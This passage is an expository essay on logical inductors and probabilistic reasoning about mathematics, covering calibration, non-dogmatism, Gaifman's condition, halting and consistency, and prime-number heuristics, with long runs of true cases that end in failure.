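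Suppose each digit sentence will cost 10 cents for a while before the process settles it. Both conditions hold, so the day-n prices tend to 10 cents. Preemptive learning doesn't explain why the reasoner should ever arrive at 10 cents, so the frequency theorem is needed.

### When a learned pattern must be real

We can also ask whether the patterns the reasoner picks up are real. If a weather forecaster is *well calibrated*, it rains on about 80 per cent of the days for which she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this for lists of decidable sentences.

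Choose two prices a and b, and let wₙ be 1 if the price of φₙ on day n is well inside the range from a to b, falling gradually to 0 at the edges. Suppose these weights add up to infinity. *Recurring calibration* is the theorem that if

(w₁T(φ₁) + … + wₙT(φₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

tends to a limit, the limit lies between a and b. If it has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often. So if a logical inductor goes on pricing sentences at between 79 and 81 cents, the proportion of them that are true can't settle at one half.

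A reasoner can easily be well calibrated without judging individual sentences well. Suppose that in every hundred sentences 60 are obviously true, while half of the other 40 are true and the reasoner can't tell which. If it gives all hundred a probability of 80 per cent, it is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of them are true. But its probability is 20 points too low for the obvious sentences and 30 points too high for the others.

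*Recurring unbiasedness* excludes this trick. For any market-generable weighting, let the bias up to day n be

(w₁(ℙ₁(φ₁) − T(φ₁)) + … + wₙ(ℙₙ(φₙ) − T(φₙ))) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The theorem is that the bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to 0. The reasoner that prices everything at 80 cents would have a constant bias of −0.2 under a weighting that selects only the obvious sentences, so it can't be a logical inductor.

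### A sound reasoner that looks badly calibrated

The words "infinitely often" seriously weaken the claim, but Garrabrant and colleagues show why they are needed with an example called *clusters*. It is a list of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in group k is "the Ack(k, k)th digit of pi is even", so the sentences in a group are either all true or all false. The list has the same structure as the coin tosses described earlier.

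Of the digits given above, 1 is odd, 6 is even and 5 is odd, so the first sentence is false, the next ten are true and the next hundred are false. After 11 sentences 91 per cent are true, and after 111 only 9 per cent are. Nobody knows whether the figure after 1,111 is 91 per cent or 1 per cent.

If the digits are unpredictable, 50 cents is the right price for the later sentences. Yet at the end of every group from the second on, a reasoner that always charged 50 cents would have a bias of at least 0.4 in one direction or the other. The bias disappears only when the proportion of true sentences passes through one half, as it does after sentence 20, when ten of the twenty are true.

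One could try to correct for the groups by judging the reasoner's probability for each sentence given how the earlier ones turned out. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this because we usually want the plain probability of one sentence. To get that for sentence 31, we would have to combine more than a billion conditional probabilities, one for each way the first thirty sentences could turn out, and many tiny errors could add up to a large one.

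A stronger result holds when the reasoner can learn how one guess turned out before making the next. Let f be an increasing function with f(n) > n that a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Suppose a market-generable weighting gives weight only to sentences numbered f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and a program can determine whether sentence f(n) is true in time at most proportional to f(n + 1). Then the bias tends to 0, rather than only returning to it.

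For example, if it takes 2ⁿ steps to find out whether sentence n is true, the theorem applies to a weighting that selects sentences 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, spaced like the one-share trader's purchases. The guarantee therefore covers only a tiny part of the list, and none of the sentences from 17 to 65,535.

The same spacing gives a version of the frequency theorem that covers the clusters. This version requires the proportion of truths to converge only for the market-generable weightings that are *patient*, meaning that their total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some fixed amount. If f grows fast enough, a patient weighting can't put a thousand times as much weight on one digit of pi as on another just because a thousand sentences depend on it. If the proportion of truths tends to one half for all patient weightings, the price of the nth cluster sentence tends to 50 cents.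 The target, here one half, may also vary from sentence to sentence.

### Nearly certain, and wrong for ever

The frequency theorem also covers some lists in which nearly all the sentences are theorems but infinitely many are false. The proof of provability induction fails for these lists. The following example is derived from the frequency theorem and depends on an assumption about the digits of pi.

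We can divide the positive whole numbers into blocks, with block k running from 2^k to 2^(k+1) − 1, and pick one number from each block. To pick from block k, we take k consecutive digits of pi, starting at position Ack(k, k), and write 1 for each odd digit and 0 for each even one. We then read the result as a binary number and add it to 2^k. For example, block 3 runs from 8 to 15. The digits of pi for this block are 5, 9 and 2, which give 110 in binary, or 6, so we pick 8 + 6 = 14.

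| Block | Numbers in it | Pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 to 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 to 31 | Depends on digits that nobody can reach |

Let sentence n be "n was not picked". A program can write out the list efficiently, and each sentence is decidable. Exactly one sentence in each block is false. The first 1,048,575 sentences fill blocks 0 to 19, so 20 of them are false.

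The assumption is that no market-generable weighting can predict the picks, in the sense that for every such weighting, the share of its weight that falls on picked numbers tends to 0. This would hold with probability 1 if the picks were truly random. Even a weighting that put all its weight on one number in each block would average only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 hits over all the blocks. Nobody has proved the assumption for the digits of pi.

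Given the assumption, the list is pseudorandom with frequency 1, so the theorem yields

ℙₙ("n was not picked") → 1.

For every margin ε, the reasoner is eventually more than 1 − ε confident of every sentence on the day it has to judge that sentence. But every block contains a false sentence, so the reasoner makes infinitely many mistakes while almost certain it is right. This doesn't conflict with what provability induction implies about refutable sentences, because by assumption no efficient program can list the false ones.

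A trader who tries to profit from these mistakes by selling one share in every sentence of block k breaks even at a price of 1 − 1/2^k dollars, which tends to $1 as k grows. If each share in block 10 sells for 99.9 cents, the trader loses a tenth of a cent on each of the 1,023 true sentences and gains 99.9 cents on the false one, a net loss of about 2 cents. At the same price in block 20, the trader would lose about $1,048, and the buyers would gain that much.

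At that price, the reasoner's doubts about the sentences in a block add up to 1, which matches the one error in the block. Its doubt about sentence n tends to 0 as n grows, but its total doubt grows without bound. If its doubt about sentence n were 1/n² instead, the total would be only about 1.64, and it would expect fewer than two errors in the whole list. The price tends to $1 in both cases, so we can't infer from the limit alone whether the errors ever stop.

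### Twin primes and the random model

Mathematicians reason about prime numbers in a similar way. *Twin primes* are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but in 1923 Hardy and Littlewood published an estimate of how many there are below any given number.

Maynard (2019), in *On the Twin Prime Conjecture*, explains a simple argument for the estimate. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, the earlier estimate of 1/ln x for a single number near x would give a probability of about 1/(ln x)² that both are prime. But they aren't independent. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, whereas n and n + 2 are both odd with probability 1/2, so we have to multiply the estimate by 2. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, but n and n + 2 do so with probability 1/3, so we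 multiply by 3/4. Continuing through all the primes gives a factor of about 1.3203, and the estimated number of pairs below N is

1.3203 × ∫₂ᴺ dx/(ln x)².

| N | Estimate | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
| 10⁹ | 3,425,308 | 3,424,506 |
| 10¹² | 1,870,559,868 | 1,870,585,220 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,177,208,491,861 | 1,177,209,242,304 |

Below one million, the estimate is within 1 per cent of the count, and below 10¹⁵ it is within one part in a million. Without the correction factor, it would give only about 6,247 pairs below one million. So the estimate's accuracy depends on finding the regularities that a purely random model leaves out.

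Leaving out a regularity can ruin an estimate. Caldwell (2021), in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, applies the 1/ln x rule to the numbers 3ⁿ − 1. The probabilities add up to infinity, which suggests infinitely many primes, but all these numbers are even, so only the first, 2, is prime. In the frequency theorem's terms, the list "3ⁿ − 1 is prime" is not pseudorandom with the frequencies that 1/ln x suggests, because an obvious rule settles each case.

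Twin primes also resemble the sparse-errors example. The statement "n and n + 2 are not both prime" is true of more than 99 per cent of the numbers below one million, and the proportion tends to 1, yet most mathematicians expect infinitely many exceptions. A logical inductor would not have to rely on frequencies here, because a trader can test n and n + 2 by trial division in time polynomial in n. The prices would therefore come to match the truth in each case.

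### Where the random model fails

In the 1930s Harald Cramér proposed a model in which each number n from 3 onwards is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The model has obvious faults, since about half of its "primes" are even. But *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's Probabilistic Model for Primes* (Pintz, 2007) recounts that for fifty years mathematicians generally believed it correctly predicted how many primes there are in longer stretches of numbers.

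The stretch from x to x + (ln x)^λ, for a fixed λ above 2, should contain about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes. For x = 10¹⁰⁰ and λ = 3, that is about 53,000 primes among some 12 million numbers. In Cramér's model, the ratio of the actual count to the expected one tends to 1 with probability 1 as x grows. Helmut Maier disproved this for the real primes in *Primes in short intervals* (1985). For every such λ, the ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin at some arbitrarily large values of x and falls below 1 by a fixed margin at others.

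The cause is that numbers with no small prime factors are unevenly spread. Of every 210 consecutive numbers, 48 are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, an average of 2.3 in every ten. But the ten numbers after any multiple of 210 include only one such number, because the other nine share a factor with 210. Maier's proof uses the same effect with the product of many more primes, and shows that the primes themselves are unevenly spread as a result.

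The exceptional stretches are rare. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, points out that Maier's theorem is compatible with an earlier result of Atle Selberg. Selberg showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that the ratio is close to 1 for almost all x, so tests of the model on randomly chosen stretches would be unlikely to reveal the problem. But multiples of a product of small primes are easy to describe, so a weighting concentrated just after them might reveal a bias that random tests miss.

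Pintz describes Andrew Granville's repair, which first removes all numbers with small prime factors and then chooses "primes" at random from the rest. The repaired model reproduces Maier's irregularities, but it still predicts too much variation in the number of primes up to x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, that number stays closer to its expected value than it would if primes were chosen independently at random. Cramér had proved the result behind this in 1920, about fifteen years before he proposed his model.

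Brent found the same excessive regularity by direct counting. He divided the numbers up to 10 million into 1,000 equal ranges and compared the number of primes in each with the expected number. If Cramér's model were right, a fit at least as close as the one he found would have a probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹⁶. For twin primes the corresponding probability was 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, so they too were more regular than the model predicts, though much less so.

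## Believing every instance without believing the general law

A reasoner that judges claims by how often similar ones have been true can be almost sure of the next claim and also almost sure that some later one will fail. Laplace's *rule of succession* shows this with simple arithmetic. If the first k cases have all been successes, the rule gives the next case a probability of success of

(k + 1)/(k + 2).

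The probability that the next N cases all succeed is

(k + 1)/(k + N + 1).

After 98 successes, the probability that the next case succeeds is 99/100. The probability that the next 9,900 cases all succeed is 99/9,999, or about 1 per cent. This probability tends to 0 as the number of further cases grows, so the rule assigns probability 0 to the general law that every case succeeds.

### Why Laplace's rule rejects the law

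The rule assumes that each case succeeds with the same unknown chance θ, independently of the others. It also assumes a *uniform prior*, so before any cases come in, θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability of k successes in a row is then the average of θᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Dividing 1/(k + N + 1) by 1/(k + 1) gives the formula for the next N cases.

A law without exceptions requires θ to be exactly 1. The uniform prior gives each range of values a probability equal to its width (1 per cent for the range from 0.99 to 1, for example), so the single value 1, and therefore the law, has probability 0 before any evidence. No run of successes can change that, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability by some factor, and any multiple of 0 is 0.

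Suppose instead that the reasoner gives the law itself a prior probability q, and spreads the remaining 1 − q uniformly over the values of θ. After k successes, the probability of the law is

q / (q + (1 − q)/(k + 1)).

The table compares the uniform prior with a prior that gives the law 1 per cent.

| Successes so far | Prior | Next case succeeds | Next 9,900 all succeed | Every case succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
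| 98 | Uniform | 99% | 1% | 0 |
| 98 | 1% for the law | 99.5% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 9,998 | Uniform | 99.99% | 50.2% | 0 |
| 9,998 | 1% for the law | 99.9999% | 99.5% | 99% |

The two priors give nearly the same probability for the next case but completely different probabilities for the law. With any positive q, however small, the probability of the law tends to 1 as the successes accumulate. So whether a long run of true cases supports a law depends on the law's initial credence, which we can't infer from a reasoner's good record on single cases.

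### The general law about prg

The program prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but PA cannot prove this general statement. PA can prove each instance, such as "prg(30) is 0, 1 or 2", so by provability induction a logical inductor's price for the nth instance tends to $1 in a timely manner.

A logical inductor also becomes confident about large batches of instances. Let f be any computable function, such as 10ⁿ or Ack(n, n), and consider the sentence

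"prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2 for every x from 1 to f(n)".

Each of these sentences is a theorem, because one can run prg on every input up to f(n), and a program can quickly write the sentences from the definition of f. Provability induction therefore applies to the batches, and their day-n prices tend to $1. For large n, the reasoner is nearly certain that the first Ack(n, n) instances are all true, although the deductive process may have proved only a few of them. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, confidence in a batch is close to zero when the batch is much larger than the number of successes observed so far.

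The law is the sentence "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2". PA cannot prove it, and cannot refute it either, because the law is true and PA proves only truths about the ordinary numbers. In their theorem on *non-dogmatism*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every sentence φ, ℙ∞(φ) is below 1 if the theory doesn't prove φ and above 0 if the theory doesn't refute φ. The limiting price of the law is therefore strictly between $0 and $1.

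If the law's price tended to $1, a trader could exploit the market by selling shares in the law at ever higher prices, just as the earlier trader bought shares in an undecidable sentence at ever lower prices.

Non-dogmatism leaves the actual figure almost entirely open. Garrabrant and colleagues give a bound that depends on κ, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. For a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes,

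C × 2^(−κ) ≤ ℙ∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ),

where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. If κ is 100, then 2^(−κ) is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The bound is therefore compatible with a limiting price for the law of 99.99 cents, and equally with one of a hundredth of a cent. The reasoner's success with the instances doesn't guarantee that its price for the law will even be high.

Unlike Laplace's rule, a logical inductor never rules a law out in the limit unless the theory refutes it. This extends to infinite lists of axioms, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. A reasoner that gave each axiom an independent probability of one half would give all of them together a probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can print a list of axioms, and the list is consistent with the theory, then the inductor's limiting probability for the first n axioms together stays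 above some fixed positive number, however large n is.

### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

The Bayesian calculation above started with a positive prior for the law and led to near certainty. A logical inductor's price for the law about prg is also positive in the limit, but it never reaches $1. They differ because the Bayesian calculation left out the possibility that every ordinary case succeeds and the law is still false.

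PA leaves this possibility open because its axioms don't fully determine what counts as a number. We can add a new name c to PA, along with the axioms c > 1, c > 2, c > 3 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these new axioms, and those would all be true if c were a large enough ordinary number. So no contradiction follows, and by a basic theorem of logic, some structure satisfies all the axioms. In that structure, c is a *non-standard number*, larger than every ordinary number.

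Since PA doesn't prove the law about prg, it has such a structure in which prg outputs something other than 0, 1 or 2 for some x. That x must be non-standard, because PA proves the instance for each ordinary number. The limiting prices of a logical inductor form a probability distribution over the complete, consistent extensions of the theory, and the law is false in some of them. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the deductive process never produces evidence against non-standard numbers.

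We can add this possibility to the earlier calculation. Give the law a prior of 1 per cent, give another 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the law fails only at non-standard numbers, and spread the remaining 98 per cent uniformly over θ. After k successes the law's probability is

0.01 / (0.02 + 0.98/(k + 1)).

The probability of the general law is about 33 per cent after 98 successes and 49.8 per cent after 9,998. It tends to 50 per cent and never exceeds it, while the probability of the next success tends to 1. More successes count against the uniform part of the prior, but they can't distinguish between the two hypotheses that predict success in every ordinary case.

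### Gaifman's condition

Many people would object that by "every number" they mean every ordinary number, and that a reasoner certain of all the instances ought to be certain of the law. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman formulated a condition that expresses this demand:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)).

It also implies, when applied to negations, that the probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)".

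A logical inductor violates this condition for the law about prg. For every n, the claim that the first n instances are all true is a theorem, so its limiting price is $1. These limiting prices therefore have a limit of $1 as n grows, but the limiting price of the law is below $1.

The condition turns out to be far too demanding for any computable reasoner. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic that satisfy Gaifman's condition and two requirements of coherence. Every theorem of PA has probability 1, and if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then

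P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

(Their printed theorem multiplies the two probabilities, apparently by mistake, since their definitions elsewhere add them.) They prove that only one assignment meets all these requirements. It gives probability 1 to every sentence true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every sentence false of them.

The twin prime conjecture shows how this happens. Take the sentence "there is a pair of twin primes above x", for some particular x. If it is true, PA can prove it by exhibiting a pair, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA can refute each candidate pair by calculation, so every finite list of candidates has probability 0 of containing a twin pair, and by Gaifman's condition the sentence also has probability 0. The conjecture is that this sentence is true for every x. If the conjecture is true, all the instances have probability 1, so every finite conjunction of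 them does too, and by Gaifman's condition so does the conjecture. If it is false, some instance has probability 0, so the conjecture does too.

A reasoner with these probabilities would have to know from the start whether there are infinitely many twin primes. The same argument applies to each additional "for every" or "there is" in a sentence, so the reasoner would have to know every other truth of arithmetic too.

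Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If an arithmetical formula defined the probabilities in the theorem, "φ has probability 1" would pick out exactly the true sentences. Mercier and colleagues therefore conclude that no arithmetical formula defines these probabilities, and so no program can compute them.

A computable market also cannot reach such probabilities in the limit. For any computable market, a formula can express "the price of φ tends to 1", meaning that for every margin there is a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. If the limiting prices were coherent and met Gaifman's condition, this formula would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

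The problem remains even if the condition covers only simple laws, such as the one about prg, where a calculation can check each instance. A program can be right about all of these laws in the limit by giving each one probability 1 until it finds a counterexample, and 0 afterwards. But this program assigns no probabilities to more complicated sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can become certain of every true law of this kind and also have coherent probabilities for all sentences in the limit. They kept computability and coherence, and gave up certainty about the laws.

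Leaving out Gaifman's condition does not avoid the difficulty if we also stipulate that the numbers are the ordinary ones. Mercier and colleagues show that if coherence means respecting whatever holds in all structures whose only members are 0, 1, 2 and so on, then coherent probabilities automatically satisfy the condition. They therefore recommend defining coherence by what PA proves, which leaves open the possibility of non-standard numbers.

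### Probabilities that a program can compute only in the limit

Mercier and colleagues drop Gaifman's condition, which lets them construct coherent probabilities that are *computable in the limit*. A program can print a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value for each sentence, but it can't compute how far the latest guess is from that value.

Their construction uses a standard procedure that goes through all the sentences in order. It accepts each sentence unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences have probability 1 and the others 0. A program can't decide in general whether a refutation exists, but it can assume there is none and revise its answer if it finds one. Averaging several such assignments gives probabilities between 0 and 1.

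Mercier and colleagues also prove that one can't do much better. No coherent probabilities of this kind can be approximated by guesses that always approach the right values from below, or by guesses that always approach them from above. Guesses from below would at least give a user a lower bound on each probability. When the probabilities are computable only in the limit, the user can't even tell whether the latest guess is too high or too low.

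Mercier and colleagues call such probabilities "wholly unsatisfying" and say that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile". They argue that statisticians' reliance on results that hold only in the limit is different, because large-sample theory gives some guarantee of how quickly estimates improve.

This criticism applies to the limiting prices of a logical inductor, which are coherent but computable only in the limit. It is especially serious for the law about prg, because nobody knows the law's limiting price and PA can neither prove nor refute the law. With a theorem, we at least know that the price should tend to $1, and a proof will eventually confirm the theorem.

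A program can, by contrast, compute the daily prices exactly, and they escape the impossibility results because they need not be coherent on any particular day. Mercier and colleagues don't discuss logical inductors, but they end by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense learns logically without knowing every theorem. A logical inductor's daily prices fit that description, but they don't fully answer the criticism, because someone who knows the day-n price of a sentence still can't tell how close that price is to its limit.

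### Programs that never halt

The difference between instances and laws also explains how a logical inductor can sensibly predict whether programs halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. But if an efficient method lists programs that all halt, provability induction applies, because running a program until it stops proves that it halts. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the price of "program n halts" tends to $1 on day n, however long the programs run. If the theory instead proves that each listed program runs forever, the price tends to $0.

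The harder case is a program that never halts although the theory cannot prove that it never halts. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it. Let q be a program that checks the even numbers above 2 one at a time and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Then q never halts, but PA doesn't refute "q halts". By non-dogmatism, the limiting price of that sentence is above 0.

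Yet the reasoner learns not to expect q to halt within any time that a program can compute. For any computable function f, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of

"q halts within f(n) steps"

tends to 0. Each of these sentences is refutable, since one can run q for f(n) steps and see that it hasn't stopped, and a program can write them quickly. The half of provability induction about refutable sentences does the rest. The theorem also covers an efficiently computable list of different programs and inputs, provided that none of the programs halts on its input.

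The restriction to computable functions is essential. Let B(n) be the longest running time among programs of at most n symbols that eventually halt. B grows too fast for any program to compute. If q has at most n symbols, then "q halts within B(n) steps" is equivalent to "q halts", because B(n) steps are enough for q to halt if it ever does. PA can prove this equivalence, so the prices of the two sentences on day n become nearly equal as n grows. The price of "q halts within B(n) steps" therefore tends to the positive limiting price of "q halts" rather than to 0.

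Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor puts such programs in the "don't hold your breath" category, along with some that do halt after an extremely long time. If a program halts after Ack(100, 100) steps, the price of "it halts" tends to $1, but it may be low for a very long time first. The theorems give an observer no way to tell from a given day's prices which programs will halt.

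### Trusting a theory for any finite length of proof

The consistency of PA is a law of the same form, namely that for every m, no PA proof of m or fewer symbols derives a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it proves each instance of this law but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, cannot prove the law itself.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any computable function f, the day-n price of

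"PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer"

tends to $1, provided that PA is consistent. In the later and shorter presentation of their work, Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from the halting theorem. A program that searches for a contradiction in PA never halts, so the reasoner learns not to expect it to halt within any computable time. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, the shortest proofs of these sentences in PA have close to 2ⁿ symbols, by the results of Friedman and Pudlák described earlier, so the reasoner is again far ahead of the proofs.

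The same holds for theories other than the one that supplies the reasoner's theorems. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, since ZFC is the stronger theory and proves that PA is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, a logical inductor over PA learns to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols.

A much simpler reasoner could do as well by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But this reasoner would trust an inconsistent theory for a very long time if the shortest contradiction were long enough. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any efficiently computable list of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor's day-n price for "theory n is inconsistent" tends to $1. The inductor learns to distrust these theories before the deductive process finds the contradictions, just as it learns to trust the instances about prg.

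The price of "PA is consistent", with no bound on the length of proofs, converges to a limit strictly between $0 and $1, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence. When prg searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1, PA can prove that the law about prg is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so the two sentences have the same limiting price.

Garrabrant and colleagues see this reserve as an advantage because it allows someone to add either the sentence or its denial to the reasoner's assumptions. The conditional price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any ψ consistent with the theory, these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ as an extra axiom. If the price of ψ had tended to 0, the division could have been unreliable.

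A person who is sure that PA is consistent can take its consistency as an axiom. The reasoner's prices for "PA is consistent" then tend to $1. But Gödel's theorem also applies to the enlarged theory, so the reasoner is still not certain that the enlarged theory is consistent.

One can also add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, the enlarged theory is too, because a contradiction in it would amount to a PA proof that PA is consistent. A logical inductor for the enlarged theory becomes nearly certain that PA has a proof of a contradiction, which is false if PA is consistent. Yet for any computable function f, the inductor also becomes nearly certain, on day n, that PA has no such proof with f(n) symbols or fewer.

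## Long runs of true cases that end in a false one

Provability induction implies that a logical inductor will come to trust a pattern that continues to hold. But it gives the reasoner no way to identify which patterns will continue to hold, and checking more cases may not help. Mathematicians have correctly checked long runs of true cases for several patterns, then later proved that the patterns fail.

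### An estimate that always seems too high

The *logarithmic integral* li(x) estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. It adds up 1/ln t, the approximate chance that a number near t is prime, over all t up to x. The estimate is slightly too high at every x that anyone has checked directly.

| x | li(x) − π(x) | The same difference divided by √x/ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 130 | 1.80 |
| 10⁹ | 1,701 | 1.11 |
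| 10¹² | 38,263 | 1.06 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,052,619 | 1.15 |
| 10¹⁸ | 21,949,555 | 0.91 |
| 10²⁴ | 17,146,907,278 | 0.95 |

In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that li(x) − π(x) changes sign infinitely often, even though the gap looks permanent and widening in the second column. His proof did not give a value of x at which the estimate is too low. Jan Büthe has since shown that there is none below 10¹⁹, and specialists think the first lies near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

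The third column shows why the early cases were misleading. Bernhard Riemann's work implies that li(x) estimates a count in which each prime counts as 1, the square of each prime as 1/2, the cube as 1/3 and so on. On average, li(x) therefore exceeds the number of primes by about √x/ln x, so the figures in the third column settle near 1. The zeros of the zeta function, which Ramanujan overlooked, add waves to this average. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, all the relevant zeros lie on one line, and the heights of the waves in the same units are about 0.14, 0.10, 0.08 and so on. Even if the twenty largest waves reached their lowest points together, they would subtract only 0.98 from the average of about 1. But the heights of all the waves add up to infinity, so li(x) falls below the number of primes whenever enough of them are low at the same time.

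Failures are extremely rare. Rubinstein and Sarnak, in *Chebyshev's Bias* (1994), measured them by giving each number x a weight of 1/x, so that the numbers from 10 to 100 count for as much as those from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰¹. On this measure, the proportion of numbers at which π(x) exceeds li(x) is about 0.00000026, or one in 3.8 million. The calculation assumes the Riemann hypothesis and that no equation with whole-number coefficients links the heights of the zeros. Lichtman, Martin and Pomerance, in *Primes in prime number races* (2019), made the same assumptions and got the same figure when they counted only prime x.

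A survey by Finch, also called *Chebyshev's Bias*, reports a conjecture of Brent's that helps explain the rarity. If it is right, the figure in the third column has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.21 for a random large x, so it would have to fall nearly five standard deviations below average for the primes to take the lead.

A table can also miss failures that lie between its entries. *Prime Number Races* (2006), by Granville and Martin, compares the number of primes of the form 4n + 3 with the number of the form 4n + 1. The 4n + 3 primes are ahead at every entry in its table from 100 to 100,000, including 1,136 to 1,125 at 20,000 and 2,583 to 2,549 at 50,000. But the 4n + 1 primes briefly take the lead between those two entries, at 26,861.

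### A list that provability induction does not cover

Let sentence n be "π(2ⁿ) is less than li(2ⁿ)". A program can write this out quickly, but every known way of counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes time exponential in n. If sentence n compared π(n) with li(n) instead, a trader could simply count the primes. As in the prg list, the sentences are quick to write out but slow to prove, and the early ones are all true.

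Provability induction assumes that all but finitely many sentences on the list are theorems. Suppose that failures occur among the powers of two as often as Rubinstein and Sarnak's measure suggests, and that no efficient method can pick them out. Then the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies applies instead, and the price of sentence n tends to about 99.99997 cents. If the failures were also independent, the first million sentences would have about a 77 per cent chance of all being true. So a run of a million true sentences would hardly help the reasoner tell this list from one made up entirely of theorems.

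No general method can tell whether every sentence in a list is a theorem. Take any program q, and let sentence n be "q has not halted after n steps". If q never halts, every sentence is a theorem. If q halts, all but finitely many are false. A method that could always distinguish these cases would decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

### Two conjectures about prime factors

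In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. Baker recounts in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024) that Pólya had checked the conjecture up to 1,500.

Up to 10, the two kinds are tied at five each, and they tie again at 16, 26, 40, 96 and 586. The odd kind then stays ahead until 906,150,256, where the two tie again, and the even kind takes the lead at 906,150,257. Pólya's own table contained nearly a thousand numbers after the tie at 586, and he could not have reached the next tie by hand in his lifetime.

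A plausible argument supported the conjecture, as did the cases. Every prime has an odd number of prime factors, namely one, while composite numbers seem about equally likely to have an odd or an even number, so the odd kind should be ahead. C. B. Haselgrove disproved the conjecture in 1958 by showing that it fails somewhere below e⁸³², a number of 362 digits. R. S. Lehman found a failure at 906,180,359 two years later, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one in 1980. The cause is again waves from the zeros of the zeta function. Near 906 million, the odd kind would be ahead by about 20,600 on average, but the waves happen to cancel the whole lead.

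The Mertens conjecture is about a similar count, which leaves out every number divisible by a square larger than 1. Each remaining number adds 1 to the total if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. Franz Mertens conjectured in 1897 that for every x above 1, the total for the numbers up to x stays strictly between −√x and √x. He had checked this up to 10,000, where the total is −23 and the limits are −100 and 100. Later calculations showed that between 200 and 10¹⁴ the total never reaches 58 per cent of either limit.

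There was still reason to doubt the conjecture, because the running total of a series of coin tosses passes this kind of limit again and again. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture. They calculated 2,000 zeros of the zeta function to about 100 decimal places and searched for a place where the largest waves nearly line up. From this they proved that the total exceeds 1.06√x for some x, but the proof doesn't identify such an x, and nobody has found one. The first failure lies above 10¹⁶ and below e raised to the power 1.59 × 10⁴⁰.

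### Seven equal integrals and an eighth

David and Jonathan Borwein published a much shorter run in 2001. Consider the integrals from 0 to infinity of

sin(x)/x,

sin(x)/x × sin(x/3)/(x/3),

sin(x)/x × sin(x/3)/(x/3) × sin(x/5)/(x/5),

and so on, with the next odd number each time. The first seven, up to the one that brings in 13, all equal π/2 exactly. The eighth, which brings in 15, is smaller than π/2 by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹. A calculation rounded to ten decimal places would show no difference.

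The run ends for the same reason it occurs. We start with a function that equals 1 between −1 and 1 and 0 everywhere else. We then replace its value at each point by the average over all points within 1/3, and do the same to the new function with 1/5, 1/7, and so on. Each integral equals π/2 times the resulting value at 0. That value stays at exactly 1 until the averages include points outside the original interval from −1 to 1, which happens when 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … exceeds 1. The sum is 0.955 through 1/13 and 1.022 through 1/15.

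If the original function instead equals 1 between −2 and 2, the pattern holds until the sum exceeds 2. The first 56 integrals then equal π/2, and the 57th falls short by about 2.3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. A person could predict both failures from the averaging argument, but not from the earlier values alone.

### Whether small numbers are a fair sample

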